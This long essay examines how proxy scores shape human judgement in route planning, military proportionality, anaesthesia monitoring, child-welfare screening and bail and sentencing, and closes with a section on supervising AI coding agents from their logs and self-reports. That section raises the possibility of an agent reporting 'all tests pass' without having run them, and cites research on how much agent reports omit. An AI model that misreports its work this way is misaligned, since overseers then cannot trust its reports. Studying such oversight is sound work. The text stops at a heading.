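Validity tests cannot settle what the construct should mean. Suppose the drone company flies 100 times a day, delivering 80 parcels to the north of a town and 20 to the south, and can reach any customer by flying over either half. One resident thinks it fair for each half to hear 50 flights. Another thinks the north should hear 80, because it gets 80 of the parcels. A display could measure either kind of fairness without error. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested". They argue that many technical disputes over how to calculate it are really disputes about values, and that the mathematics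 makes them harder for the people affected to join. A designer who labels a reading "fairness: 92%" has taken a side without saying which. The label "Flights shared equally between north and south: 92%" at least tells residents which definition the designer chose, so they can object to it.

### Standards that change during review

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people often can't state their criteria in advance, so designers can't always avoid imposing their own criteria by asking people for theirs. The paper presents EvalGen, a program for developers who need to check large numbers of language-model outputs. EvalGen suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, and generates several automatic checks for each one. Meanwhile, the developer marks sample outputs "good" or "bad", and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those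 marks.

Nine practitioners graded outputs from a model that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered many of their criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

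The same wording could also stand for different standards. All nine had a criterion that ruled out hashtags, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which tested for the hashtag character and suited only the second. When asked whether the checks matched their grades, the nine gave ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale.

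The study is small, and each session lasted at most 75 minutes, on a task that most participants had not chosen. It shows that criteria can change during review, but not how often they do or whether they settle later. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns is also ambiguous. The two participants may have realised that they had never wanted the stricter rule, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could deliver. Someone who had written down why they wanted proper nouns could tell which had happened.

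A designer can allow for drift in people's criteria by showing them a varied sample before asking for criteria; one participant suggested at least 20 examples. The display should also keep each version of a criterion with its date and reason, show which past verdicts a new version would reverse, and let people change earlier grades. Otherwise, a reviewer may mark an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades, as one participant did twice, which makes the record look more consistent but reflect the reviewer's judgement less accurately.

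Three of the nine also found it hard to keep every criterion in mind while giving a single mark, and wanted to grade each criterion separately. A single mark also doesn't show which criterion an output failed.

### Two routes and one hidden weight

Combining criteria into one score is convenient, but it can conceal the choice that decides the result. Suppose that the drone company's planning program offers two routes for a regular delivery, scored from 0 to 1 (all numbers here are invented):

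| | Speed | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Route B | 0.5 | 0.8 |

If the program puts a weight w on speed and the rest on quiet, then

score = w × speed + (1 − w) × quiet

With a weight of 0.7 on speed, Route A beats Route B by 0.72 to 0.59. With a weight of 0.3, B wins by 0.71 to 0.48. If w is the weight on speed, the scores are equal when 0.3 + 0.6w = 0.8 − 0.3w, so w is about 0.56. A planner who sees only "Route A: 0.72" can't tell that anyone chose a weight, or that a moderate change to it would reverse the ranking.

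Few people have an opinion on whether speed deserves 0.56 of the weight, but the question is easier in ordinary units. Suppose that a speed score of 0 means 20 minutes and a score of 1 means 10 minutes, while a quiet score of 0 means 70 decibels and a score of 1 means 50. Route A then takes 11 minutes at 64 decibels, and route B takes 15 minutes at 54. The planner has to decide whether saving 4 minutes is worth 10 more decibels, a tradeoff that a resident could also discuss. Most people would hear the 10-decibel increase as roughly twice as loud.

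The ranking depends on the endpoints of the scales as well as the weights. With equal weights, B wins by 0.65 to 0.60. If the designer stretches the quiet scale to run from 80 decibels down to 40, A's quiet score becomes 0.4 and B's becomes 0.65. A then wins by 0.65 to about 0.58, even though the weights and measurements have not changed. A supervisor therefore cannot interpret a weight unless the display also shows the range it applies to.

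Some preferences can't be expressed as weights. Suppose a third route scores 0.6 for speed and 0.55 for quiet. No weighting would rank it first, because either A or B would always score higher. But a town council that wanted to avoid doing badly on either criterion could reasonably choose it. A rule against flying low over a hospital can't be expressed as a weight either. If the program trades noise there against speed, it will choose a route that breaks the rule whenever that route is fast enough.

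### What each design costs

An interface can present such a choice in at least six ways. The drawbacks in this table are inferred from how the designs work, not from experimental results.

| What the planner sees | Time needed | Effect on consistency |
|---|---|---|
| One score | Seconds | The same inputs always give the same ranking, with the same hidden weight |
| A score for each criterion | Longer, and more with every criterion | Two planners may choose differently from the same figures |
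| Weights that the planner can adjust | Minutes | A planner can adjust them until a favourite wins |
| The assumptions behind the score | A few minutes' reading, which people may skip | Planners can at least see why their results differ |
| Alternatives side by side, in minutes and decibels | Grows with the number of alternatives | The choice depends on who drew up the list |
| The case itself, such as a test flight to listen to | Hours | People notice different things, and one vivid case may outweigh all the figures |

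Of these designs, only direct access to the case can reveal what the company never thought to measure, such as a whine that people find unbearable at 54 decibels. It is far too slow for 200 routine deliveries a day, but a planner choosing between two permanent routes over a town could spend an afternoon listening to both, preferably with some of the people who would live under them.

For routine choices, a designer can keep the single score and add the point where the ranking would change, such as "A leads if speed has more than 56% of the weight." If the company has agreed that speed should have between 60% and 80%, A ranks first throughout that range and the planner can move on. If it has agreed only on 40% to 70%, the program should hand the choice to the planner, who then spends time on the cases where values affect the result.

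Fixing the weights before anyone sees the routes would stop planners from adjusting the weights to favour a particular route. But criteria drift suggests that people can't choose sensible weights without seeing any routes. As a compromise, planners could practise on old routes, then fix the weights for a few months and record a reason for any exception. If the exceptions all depart from the weights in the same direction, the weights probably need changing.

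### The case for letting a formula decide

Research comparing statistical rules with expert judgement offers a serious argument against giving people this much room for judgement. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that simple statistical rules usually predicted at least as well as trained clinicians. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, statistical methods did substantially better in a third to just under half of the studies, while experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16%.

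Much of the advantage probably comes from consistency. A formula always gives the same answer to the same case, and people often don't. Suppose the weight that a planner puts on speed varies from day to day between 0.45 and 0.65. Given the same two routes each day, the planner will choose A a little under half the time and B otherwise. These reversals matter little by the planner's own standards, since the two scores are close in that range. But the planner would have no good answer for a resident who asked why the drones were back.

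This evidence is a good reason to use formulas for prediction. If the company wants to know how many residents will complain about route A, it should probably fit a model to past complaints rather than ask its most experienced planner. A designer who lets planners override that forecast needs evidence that their overrides improve it.

The studies could compare formulas with experts because each prediction could be checked against an outcome, such as whether the patient relapsed. A weight can't be checked this way, because even after counting the complaints, the company would still have to judge how many are worth accepting to save 4 minutes. A formula fitted to the planner's past choices would apply the planner's average weights more consistently than the planner does, but it would also reproduce any habit of ignoring people who don't complain.

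Someone also has to choose what the formula predicts. The programmes for patients with complex illnesses used statistical prediction, but they went wrong by predicting cost. A formula can narrow the gap between a proxy and what it stands for if someone has defined that target well. It can also apply a threshold or weight evenly, but people have to supply the reasons for choosing that threshold or weight.

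### Civilian harm and military advantage

In war, a commander who plans an attack must both predict its effects and make a judgement about values. The rule of proportionality in international humanitarian law prohibits attacks that may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people affected by war, accepts that computers can help predict civilian casualties. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) says that some states have computerised these estimates, and that commanders use them as "one source of information" in judging proportionality. It adds that careful use of AI may reduce harm to civilians by making the analysis of information faster and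 more complete. The evidence on statistical prediction gives this some support, but the ICRC also warns that good data are hard to get in war, where opponents deceive each other and conditions change quickly.

Suppose a display reads "expected civilian deaths: 4, likely range 1 to 9" and the estimate is well calibrated. The number would be the same whether the target was a radar guiding missiles or a nearly empty store. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out what the commander still has to establish.

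The harm to civilians includes injuries and damage to civilian objects as well as deaths. It also includes reasonably foreseeable indirect effects, however distant or delayed. If the strike cuts the power to a water plant and people fall ill a month later, that harm belongs in the assessment. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes machine-learning tools that combine data on urban density with the location of critical infrastructure, which could help assess such effects. A display should still list what its estimate leaves out, because a commander may otherwise mistake an estimate of 4 deaths for the whole harm.

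The commander also has to judge the military advantage, and an estimate of civilian deaths doesn't help with that. The advantage must be substantial and relatively close, not speculative, and it can change within hours. For example, civilian transport that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is a military target only while it is carrying them, and destroying it at another time would probably bring no advantage. States disagree about whether to judge the advantage of each strike or of an attack as a whole.

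Then the commander has to decide whether the harm would be excessive compared with the advantage. Deaths and military advantage have no common unit, so a program that weighed them would need an exchange rate, like the one between minutes and decibels, and someone would have to choose it. Unlike the grandmother, the commander isn't free to apply a personal standard, but is bound by law and remains accountable for the decision. A display that adjusts to its user's preferences is therefore not enough.

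Even an attack that passes this test may be unlawful if the attacker could feasibly have reduced the harm. When several targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one expected to endanger civilians least. These rules are a strong reason to show alternatives side by side. A second line reading "same target at 3 a.m.: expected civilian deaths 1, likely range 0 to 3" might change the decision more than a better estimate for the first option.

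In its 2025 submission, the ICRC asks developers for interfaces that don't overwhelm users, that let them challenge an output, and that show how much weight each dataset carries and how current it is. These sensible requests deal mainly with the prediction. Comments on an expert report commissioned by the ICRC add that commanders may consider estimates of collateral damage, but that technical indicators can never replace the judgements the law requires of people. A designer can reflect this by leaving the field for the legal judgement blank until the commander fills it in with reasons, because a green "proportionate" beside the estimate would invite the commander simply to agree.

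Maathuis and Scharringa propose automating more of the proportionality assessment with a model that combines neural networks with fuzzy logic, which lets a value belong partly to a category such as "high". The model estimates both collateral damage and military advantage. It could be more consistent than a tired commander, and might flag a decision that differs sharply from earlier ones. But people have to supply its standard of proportionality through rules or examples. Investigators can correct the casualty estimate by counting the dead after a strike, but they can't measure whether that number was excessive.

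Critics worry that the numbers will change the standard itself. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) traces attempts to quantify targeting from the Vietnam War to current AI, and argues that relying too heavily on such models could make civilian harm seem normal. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection may gradually weaken as states substitute probabilities for legal assessment. Neither warning is based on measurements of how commanders behave. The developers who relaxed "all" to "most" show that people can adjust a standard to what a system produces, but a study of nine people grading tweets is weak evidence about war. Armies could test for the effect by giving commanders the same written cases with and without an estimate and comparing their decisions and reasons.

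Researchers disagree less about whether human judgement is needed than about what it requires in practice. A 2020 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute separates legal, ethical and operational reasons for human control. An accurate casualty estimate may meet a commander's operational needs but leave the legal and ethical questions open. In *Human-Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Ioana Puscas points out that an interface lets an operator monitor a remote system and take back control, but how well this works also depends on the operator's training and the conditions of use.

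Autonomous weapons make the judgement harder because they select and strike targets without further human intervention. The person who activates one doesn't know exactly what it will hit, when or where, so no display can show an estimate for a particular strike. The ICRC's 2026 paper concludes that users must judge every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and period of operation, and recommends using such weapons only where no civilians are present. SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021) notes continuing debate over how far existing law already limits these weapons. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president again called for a binding agreement, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

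## Scores shown to anaesthetists, child-welfare workers and judges

There is little evidence on how commanders use casualty estimates, but researchers have studied three other professions in which people see a number that doesn't measure what they have to judge. Anaesthetists see an index of brain activity and must judge whether a patient is unaware of the operation. Child-welfare workers see a prediction about a family's future contact with the authorities and must decide whether a child may be in danger now. Judges see a risk score and must decide whether to release a defendant, or how long a sentence should be.

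### An index of brain activity

Anaesthetists often paralyse the patient with a muscle relaxant as well as giving an anaesthetic. If too little anaesthetic reaches the brain, the patient may wake during surgery and be unable to move or call out. *Bispectral index monitoring to prevent awareness during anaesthesia* (Myles, Leslie and colleagues, 2004) puts the frequency of such awareness at 0.1 to 0.2% of surgical patients. *Reassessing pharmacologic amnesia* explains that heart rate and blood pressure are unreliable guides to the depth of anaesthesia. The muscle relaxant also prevents the movement that would otherwise warn the anaesthetist.

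Anaesthetists can also use the bispectral index, a number from 0 to 100 that software calculates from the strength and frequency of brain waves picked up by electrodes on the forehead. The index usually falls as sedation deepens, and a common target during surgery is 40 to 60, but it is only a proxy for unconsciousness. Berger-Estilita, Absalom and Gelb (2026), in *Making brain monitoring routine*, write that readings overlap considerably between levels of sedation, so no single threshold separates conscious patients from unconscious ones.

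Myles and colleagues tested whether monitoring the bispectral index prevents awareness during surgery. They randomly assigned 2,463 adults at high risk of awareness to anaesthesia guided by the index or to routine care. Observers who did not know which group each patient was in assessed the patients three times over the 30 days after surgery. Two of the 1,225 patients in the index group had been aware, compared with 11 of the 1,238 in routine care. The reduction was 82%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 98%. Anaesthetists would have to monitor 138 such patients to prevent one case, at a total cost of about $2,200.

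Routine care is a weak comparison, however, because anaesthetists can also measure how much anaesthetic gas a patient breathes out and set an alarm for when it drops too low. In *Anesthesia Awareness and the Bispectral Index*, Avidan, Zhang and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 2,000 high-risk patients to the index or to gas monitoring. They found two definite cases of awareness in each group, among 967 patients assessed in the index group and 974 in the gas group. The trial was too small to rule out a modest difference. But its confidence interval extends only to 0.57 percentage points, so the index is unlikely to improve on gas monitoring by as much as it improved on routine care (0.73 points).

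Avidan, Burnside and colleagues (2011) compared the two methods again in *Prevention of intraoperative awareness in a high-risk surgical population*. Audible alerts for high and low gas concentrations appeared to be at least as effective as the index, according to *Device no better than cheaper alternatives for preventing intraoperative awareness*, a summary from WashU, where Avidan worked.

Berger-Estilita and colleagues, who want hospitals to adopt brain monitoring as standard, object that these trials compared two alarm strategies. Anaesthetists in the index group had no set procedure for responding to a reading. The gas group had an alarm that many patients never get, because machines do not routinely come with a lower limit set and many clinicians don't know how to set one. The 2008 results partly support this objection. Patients in both groups received nearly identical average concentrations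 of gas, so the index had hardly changed what the anaesthetists did.

*Effectiveness Assessment of Bispectral Index Monitoring Compared with Conventional Monitoring* (Gu, Hao and colleagues, 2024), the newest review with pooled results, does not settle whether the index prevents awareness. It combined 40 trials, and those that counted awareness covered 8,659 patients. The risk was 37% lower with the index, but the confidence interval runs from 74% lower to 53% higher, so the index might prevent most cases or none. The evidence for faster recovery is clearer. On average, patients monitored with the index opened their eyes about a minute earlier and left the recovery room seven minutes earlier, although Gu and colleagues found signs of publication bias in both results.

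Kumar, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Bispectral index-guided versus standard anaesthesia monitoring for intraoperative awareness prevention*, studied 200 patients and found no definite awareness in either group. At the usual rate, one would expect less than half a case among 200 patients, so more small trials will not settle whether the index prevents awareness. Anaesthetists used about a quarter less gas with the index, which suggests it may be more useful for avoiding too much anaesthetic than for detecting too little.

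### High readings in sleeping patients, low readings in waking ones

The index can be wrong in both directions. In *Reduction in the incidence of awareness using BIS monitoring*, two patients, or 0.04% of those monitored, remembered being awake while an anaesthetist inserted their breathing tube. In both, the index had been above 60 for at least four minutes. But 19% of all monitored patients had readings above 60 for that long while going under. In a group of about 5,000, that is about 950 patients, compared with the two who remembered being awake.

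The likelihood ratio of such an episode is therefore about 5 (1/0.19), though two cases may be too few to support an estimate. A high reading is a reason to check the anaesthetic, and the anaesthetist can easily give a little more.

A falsely low reading is more dangerous, because it gives the anaesthetist no reason to act. In a 2015 experiment cited by Berger-Estilita and colleagues, Peter Schuller and colleagues gave ten fully awake volunteers muscle relaxants but no anaesthetic. The researchers kept the drug out of one forearm so that each volunteer could still signal. The index fell as low as 44 on one version of the monitor and 47 on another, both within the target range for surgery. In some volunteers it stayed below 60 for several minutes.

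Those were the extremes. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2*, an article for anaesthetists, reports that the median reading fell to 66 with one drug and 73 with the other. The original brain waves did not change, except that they no longer contained interference from muscles and eye movements. The software had apparently been treating signals from the forehead muscles as a sign of wakefulness, and the drugs stopped those signals. Schuller later played the same recordings to a different brand of monitor and got essentially the same result.

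The experiment shows that a paralysed person can be wide awake with a reading of 44. The reading is least trustworthy in paralysed patients, who cannot move to show that they are conscious. The experiment can't show how often surgical patients are awake with a low reading, since none of the volunteers had received an anaesthetic.

Even the trials measured patients' experience only indirectly, by counting those who later remembered being awake. In other studies, researchers kept one forearm free of muscle relaxant and asked anaesthetised patients to move it. Some moved it but later remembered nothing, and researchers still disagree about what such patients experience. A monitor that predicted recall perfectly might therefore not show whether a patient was frightened or in pain at the time.

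A better display would show the anaesthetist more than one number. Berger-Estilita and colleagues recommend showing the original brain waves, and a chart of their frequencies over time, beside the index. Someone trained to read the waves could have seen that Schuller's volunteers were awake. The screen could also mark when the patient last received a muscle relaxant, since the drug may lower the index, and show the concentration of anaesthetic gas in the patient's breath, which doesn't depend on the forehead muscles. If the anaesthetic goes into a vein, there is no gas to measure and the brain waves matter more. Showing the age of the reading would also help, because the index can lag as much as a minute behind a patient's arousal, according to WashU.

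Using these additions takes training, and Berger-Estilita and colleagues acknowledge that not all anaesthetists learn to read brain waves. They also acknowledge that it is still uncertain how much brain monitoring improves patient outcomes.

### A family's score from 1 to 20

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, child-welfare call screeners answer a hotline for suspected abuse and neglect. The law requires an investigation for some allegations, such as sexual abuse. For many others, the screener decides whether to "screen in" the case, which means sending someone to investigate. The screener may frighten a family by ordering an unnecessary investigation, or leave a child in danger by not ordering one that was needed.

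Since August 2016, the screeners have also seen a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The first version collected records on everyone connected with the call, including their past contact with child welfare, use of public benefits, criminal history and behavioural health (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). One statistical model estimated the chance that officials would place each child outside the home. Another estimated the chance that someone would call the hotline about the child again. The tool converted each estimate into a rank from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest rank that any child received from either model.

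Suppose a call concerns three children with placement scores of 4, 7 and 9 and scores for another call of 6, 8 and 17 (these numbers are invented). The screener sees only "17". That number does not show which child it refers to, or that it is the score for another call and that the predicted risk of placement is much lower. The scale only ranks cases against each other, so 17 out of 20 does not mean an 85% probability of either outcome.

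Both predicted events depend on people's decisions, so they can differ from actual harm. Officials decide on a placement, and neighbours or teachers decide whether to call. Injuries that nobody reports don't appear in the records, and a child's mistaken removal still counts as a correct prediction. The county has described the tool's target in several ways. Its Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2019) wrote that the tool predicted later foster care placement. One of the department's web pages, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, refers to "future involvement in child welfare", and another with the same title refers to the likelihood of "experiencing harm within two years". The first two descriptions refer to recorded events, but the third refers to the harm those events are meant to stand for, and a screener who read it might take the score for a direct estimate of danger.

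Official evaluations of the tool's benefits depend on similar records. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency then took further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody called about the child again within two months. These measures are practical, but the second would count a decision as accurate even if the child was neglected and nobody reported it in that time.

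### When the screen showed the wrong score

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been showing wrong scores. Database queries had returned zeros for information that was on record, so the scores were based on incomplete histories. Most scores were close to the correct values, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared both versions with the screeners' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the launch, excluding those where the screener had no choice.

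The screeners were using the tool. They sent about 45% of cases for investigation both before and after the launch, but afterwards they chose more of the high-scoring ones. Where the recalculated placement score was 18 or more, the investigation rate rose from 58% to 71%. The tool labelled cases with a displayed placement score of 18 or more "mandatory screen-in", but a screener could decline to investigate if a supervisor approved. Screeners and supervisors sent only 66% of the cases with this label for investigation.

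The screeners also departed from the scores more often when the scores were wrong. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low, they investigated high-risk cases about as often as when the tool had flagged them correctly.

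Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference only in the highest range, where the investigation rate for wrongly flagged cases was 57%. Screeners may find it easier to act on a worrying detail in a call than on the absence of one, and they may reasonably prefer an unnecessary visit to missing a child at risk. The study cannot separate these explanations.

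The results also do not show that screeners recognised a faulty score. A screener who read the records carefully and gave the displayed score only modest weight would have produced much the same pattern. The recalculated score is only a prediction of placement or another call, so agreeing with it does not prove that a decision protected a child. The outcomes of the investigations give some further support. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. But the investigators may have relied on some of the same records as the screeners.

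Besides the score, screeners had the call itself and the county's data system, where the missing information was still correct. They had also learnt to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool didn't show which facts had gone into a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of these facts might have exposed the error, but they also suggest that workers might have trusted it and stopped looking at the original records. For example, a list that read "previous referrals: 0" would have alerted only workers who checked those records.

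A better display would label the score with the event it predicts, the child it concerns and the probability on which the rank is based. It would distinguish "none on record" from "query returned nothing", which would have made the zeros less convincing. It could also link each fact to the original record, so that users could check it in seconds.

### The tool today

The screeners' successes date from 2016 and 2017, and the county introduced a second version of the tool in December 2018. Allegheny County DHS still describes the tool as part of its screening process. Staff use the score with their own expertise to decide whether to open an investigation, offer services or choose less intrusive support. According to Allegheny County DHS (2024), Los Angeles County and three counties in Colorado use similar aids. Screeners without such aids seldom rely on judgement alone, since about two-thirds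 of US states use some version of Structured Decision Making, a manual risk tool.

The tool's treatment of disabled parents has become a focus of the criticism. HRDAG (2023), a human rights data group that examined the tool with the American Civil Liberties Union, reported concerns that it was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities. A record of past treatment can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how someone looks after a child today. If the screen showed how old the most influential records were, a screener could at least see when a high score was based mainly on something from ten years ago.

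In April 2026 the advocacy group NCCPR (2026) reported that a federal judge had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a disabled couple. The couple allege that the county's child-welfare agency took their child because of their disabilities. NCCPR links the case to the tool, but the defendants are people, and the ruling does not establish that the allegations are true.

An Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center found that families and their lawyers are not allowed to know the scores. A parent could recognise that a record belongs to someone else with the same name, or that a treatment ended years ago. The screener can ask about such details during a call only if the parent is the caller.

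### Risk scores in court

A judge hears from the defence as well as the prosecution, so an error in the record is more likely to be found. But the judge also has to decide what a given risk justifies. At a first hearing in the United States, a judge may release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or set cash bail. Many courts give the judge a score from the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates the risk of missed court dates and new crimes from facts such as the person's age, charges and record.

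*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a court where a fixed formula combines three risk scores with other information, including the local authorities' resources and tolerance for misbehaviour, and recommends either a signature bond or cash bail. The recommendation therefore depends partly on a threshold that somebody chose. Suppose that 10 of every 100 people with a certain score would be arrested again if released (these numbers are also invented). A court that tolerates a risk of 15% would recommend a signature bond for all of them, and one that tolerates 8% would recommend cash bail. If all 100 then stayed in jail because they could not pay, the court would prevent ten arrests but also hold 90 people who would not have been arrested again.

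Court records alone can't easily show whether the advice improves decisions, because judges who welcome scores may differ from judges who don't. Imai and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, therefore ran what they describe as the first real-world field experiment of this kind. They gave the judge the scores and the recommendation in randomly selected cases and withheld them in the others. The judge chose a signature bond in about 75% of the cases without this information. In roughly 21% of all cases without it, the judge chose a signature bond although the formula would have recommended cash bail.

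The disagreement in that 21% does not by itself show that either the judge or the formula was wrong. The judge may have known something about the defendant that was missing from the record, or may have tolerated more risk than the formula allowed. Later behaviour helps to test the first explanation, though only for people who were free to reoffend or miss court, and it cannot settle the second. The trial also never let the formula decide by itself, and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* develops statistical methods for comparing that option with a judge working alone or with advice.

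Courts that adopted such scores expected to jail far fewer people, but the early field studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues reviewed found a much smaller effect or none, largely because judges differed so much in how often they followed the advice.

A recommendation can still strongly affect close decisions. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that judges face less blame for a mistake when they can point to the recommendation after a released defendant commits a crime. If so, a display can change a decision without giving the judge new information about the defendant. Judges also differed in how far they followed the recommendations, and Albright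 found that lenient ones widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

### Judges who depart from the score on purpose

Sentencing provides the clearest evidence that professionals may have a reason for ignoring an accurate prediction. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied courts that introduced risk scores for sentencing. Judges responded to the scores but departed from the associated recommendations in systematic ways. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

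An earlier version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* reports that defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores shorter ones, but that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Judges were also consistently lenient with young defendants, despite their high risk of reoffending.

Many people think that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime. On that view, youth raises the score but lowers the deserved punishment, and a judge cannot learn from the score how to balance the two. Someone who thinks a sentence should only prevent crime will see this leniency as a failure to use the tool, but the judges may have understood the prediction and been pursuing another aim. The statistical evidence against expert judgement is therefore of limited use here.

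A more useful display would separate the prediction from the recommendation. It could show how many of 100 similar people missed court or were arrested again, and for what, since a missed appointment and a violent attack need different responses. It could also show the threshold, who chose it, and how close the defendant is to it. For sentencing, it could show how much of the score comes from age. A judge who saw "high risk; medium if the defendant were 40" would know that the defendant's youth, a possible reason for leniency, had raised the rating. These proposals are based on the studies' findings, but the studies did not test them, and a judge with two minutes for each hearing might read only the recommendation.

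### What else people could see

The three professions had very different chances of correcting a poor reading.

| Reading | Other information | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Brain index too low after a muscle relaxant | Brain waves and gas concentration, if shown; no movement, and unreliable heart rate and blood pressure | Volunteers could signal with a free forearm, which surgical patients normally cannot do |
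| Family score too low because of missing data | The call and the correct records | Screeners investigated these cases about twice as often as others with similar displayed scores |
| Risk score that a judge does not follow | The hearing, the case file and the judge's own aims | Judges departed from the advice, but often for reasons unrelated to its accuracy |

The call screeners did best, and they had correct information from outside the faulty calculation. But if someone had entered an allegation under the wrong name, the score would have matched the records, and the screeners could have caught the mistake only from the call.

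The three professions also get different feedback on their decisions. An anaesthetist can ask patients afterwards what they remember, but would usually hear of only one or two who remember being awake during surgery in every 1,000. A screener learns much more about families who receive a visit than about those who don't. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but can't find out whether someone kept in jail would have stayed out of trouble. These professionals may therefore learn little about when a score is wrong, even after years of using it.

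De-Arteaga and colleagues raise a related doubt about the screeners. Those who worked around the wrong scores had learnt the job without any score, by reading the records themselves. It is unclear whether someone who joined after 2016 and had always seen the score first would have done as well.

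## Checking the work of AI agents from logs, summaries and alerts

The call screeners in Allegheny County could work around a faulty score because they had records that the scoring tool had not produced. Someone who supervises an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions, often has to start from the agent's own account of what it did. For example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a fault in a program, does something else for half an hour, and comes back to a message in which the agent reports that it has found the cause and changed two files, and that all the tests pass.

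A fuel gauge can be wrong, but an engineer decided what it should measure and can test it on a bench. Nobody designed the sentence "all tests pass" in an AI agent's summary. The model that did the work may have written it after running the tests, after running them and then changing the program again, or without running them at all. The sentence looks the same in each case, so the supervisor has to trace it to its source every time.

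### Plan, log and self-report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, distinguish three records that an agent leaves behind (the examples here are invented).

| Record | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent writes it before or during the work | "I'll find the fault, fix it and run the tests" |
| Log | The software that runs the agent records each action as it happens | Opened a file, searched for a word, changed a line, ran a command |
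| Self-report | The agent writes it at the end | "Fixed the fault. All tests pass." |

The agent doesn't write the log, so a supervisor can use the log to check the summaries and alerts. But the log is long, and it lists commands and files without explaining what they were for. If it shows that the agent sent a command but not what the command did, it also has the same fault as the lamp at Three Mile Island, which showed that a valve had been signaled to close but not whether it had closed.

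The supervisor usually sees the self-report first and has to open the log separately. Many products also show a trace, which mixes log entries with the agent's own descriptions of its steps. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 74% said they reviewed the agent's changes by hand, and 67% said they checked its logs, steps or written reasoning. About 63% had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee steps in when an agent "claims to have done something but doesn't show me the changes". The survey did not observe respondents at work, and they may have overstated how carefully they check.

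### One action in eleven

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of an agent's work appears in its self-report, using a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. About 83% of the sessions used Anthropic's Claude Code.

Their first measure is omission, the share of logged actions that the report leaves out:

omission = 1 − (actions the report mentions / actions in the log)

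The average was 0.906, so a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions, or about one in eleven.

Their second measure, recoverability, tests how much of the log someone could work out from the report alone. They gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action it implied, such as reading a file or running a command. They then compared this list with the log:

recoverability = 2 × matching actions / (actions listed + actions in the log)

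A score of 1 means the list matches the log exactly. The average was 0.20, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

Suppose an agent reads 12 files, changes four and runs four commands, and its report mentions two of the changes and one command. Omission is 17/20, or 0.85. If the model lists only those three actions, recoverability is 2 × 3 / (3 + 20), or 0.26, even though the report is correct.

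The length of the reports explains much of the result. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions must omit at least 55 of them, an omission rate of 0.93. The actual median was 0.95. Even a claim such as "updated all 12 test files" counts as mentioning only one action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report is bound to be shorter than a log. Readers of these reports see little of the process, but the results don't show that agents hide anything.

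A high omission score is not a useful warning sign either. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's code, omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions.

### Claims without evidence in the log

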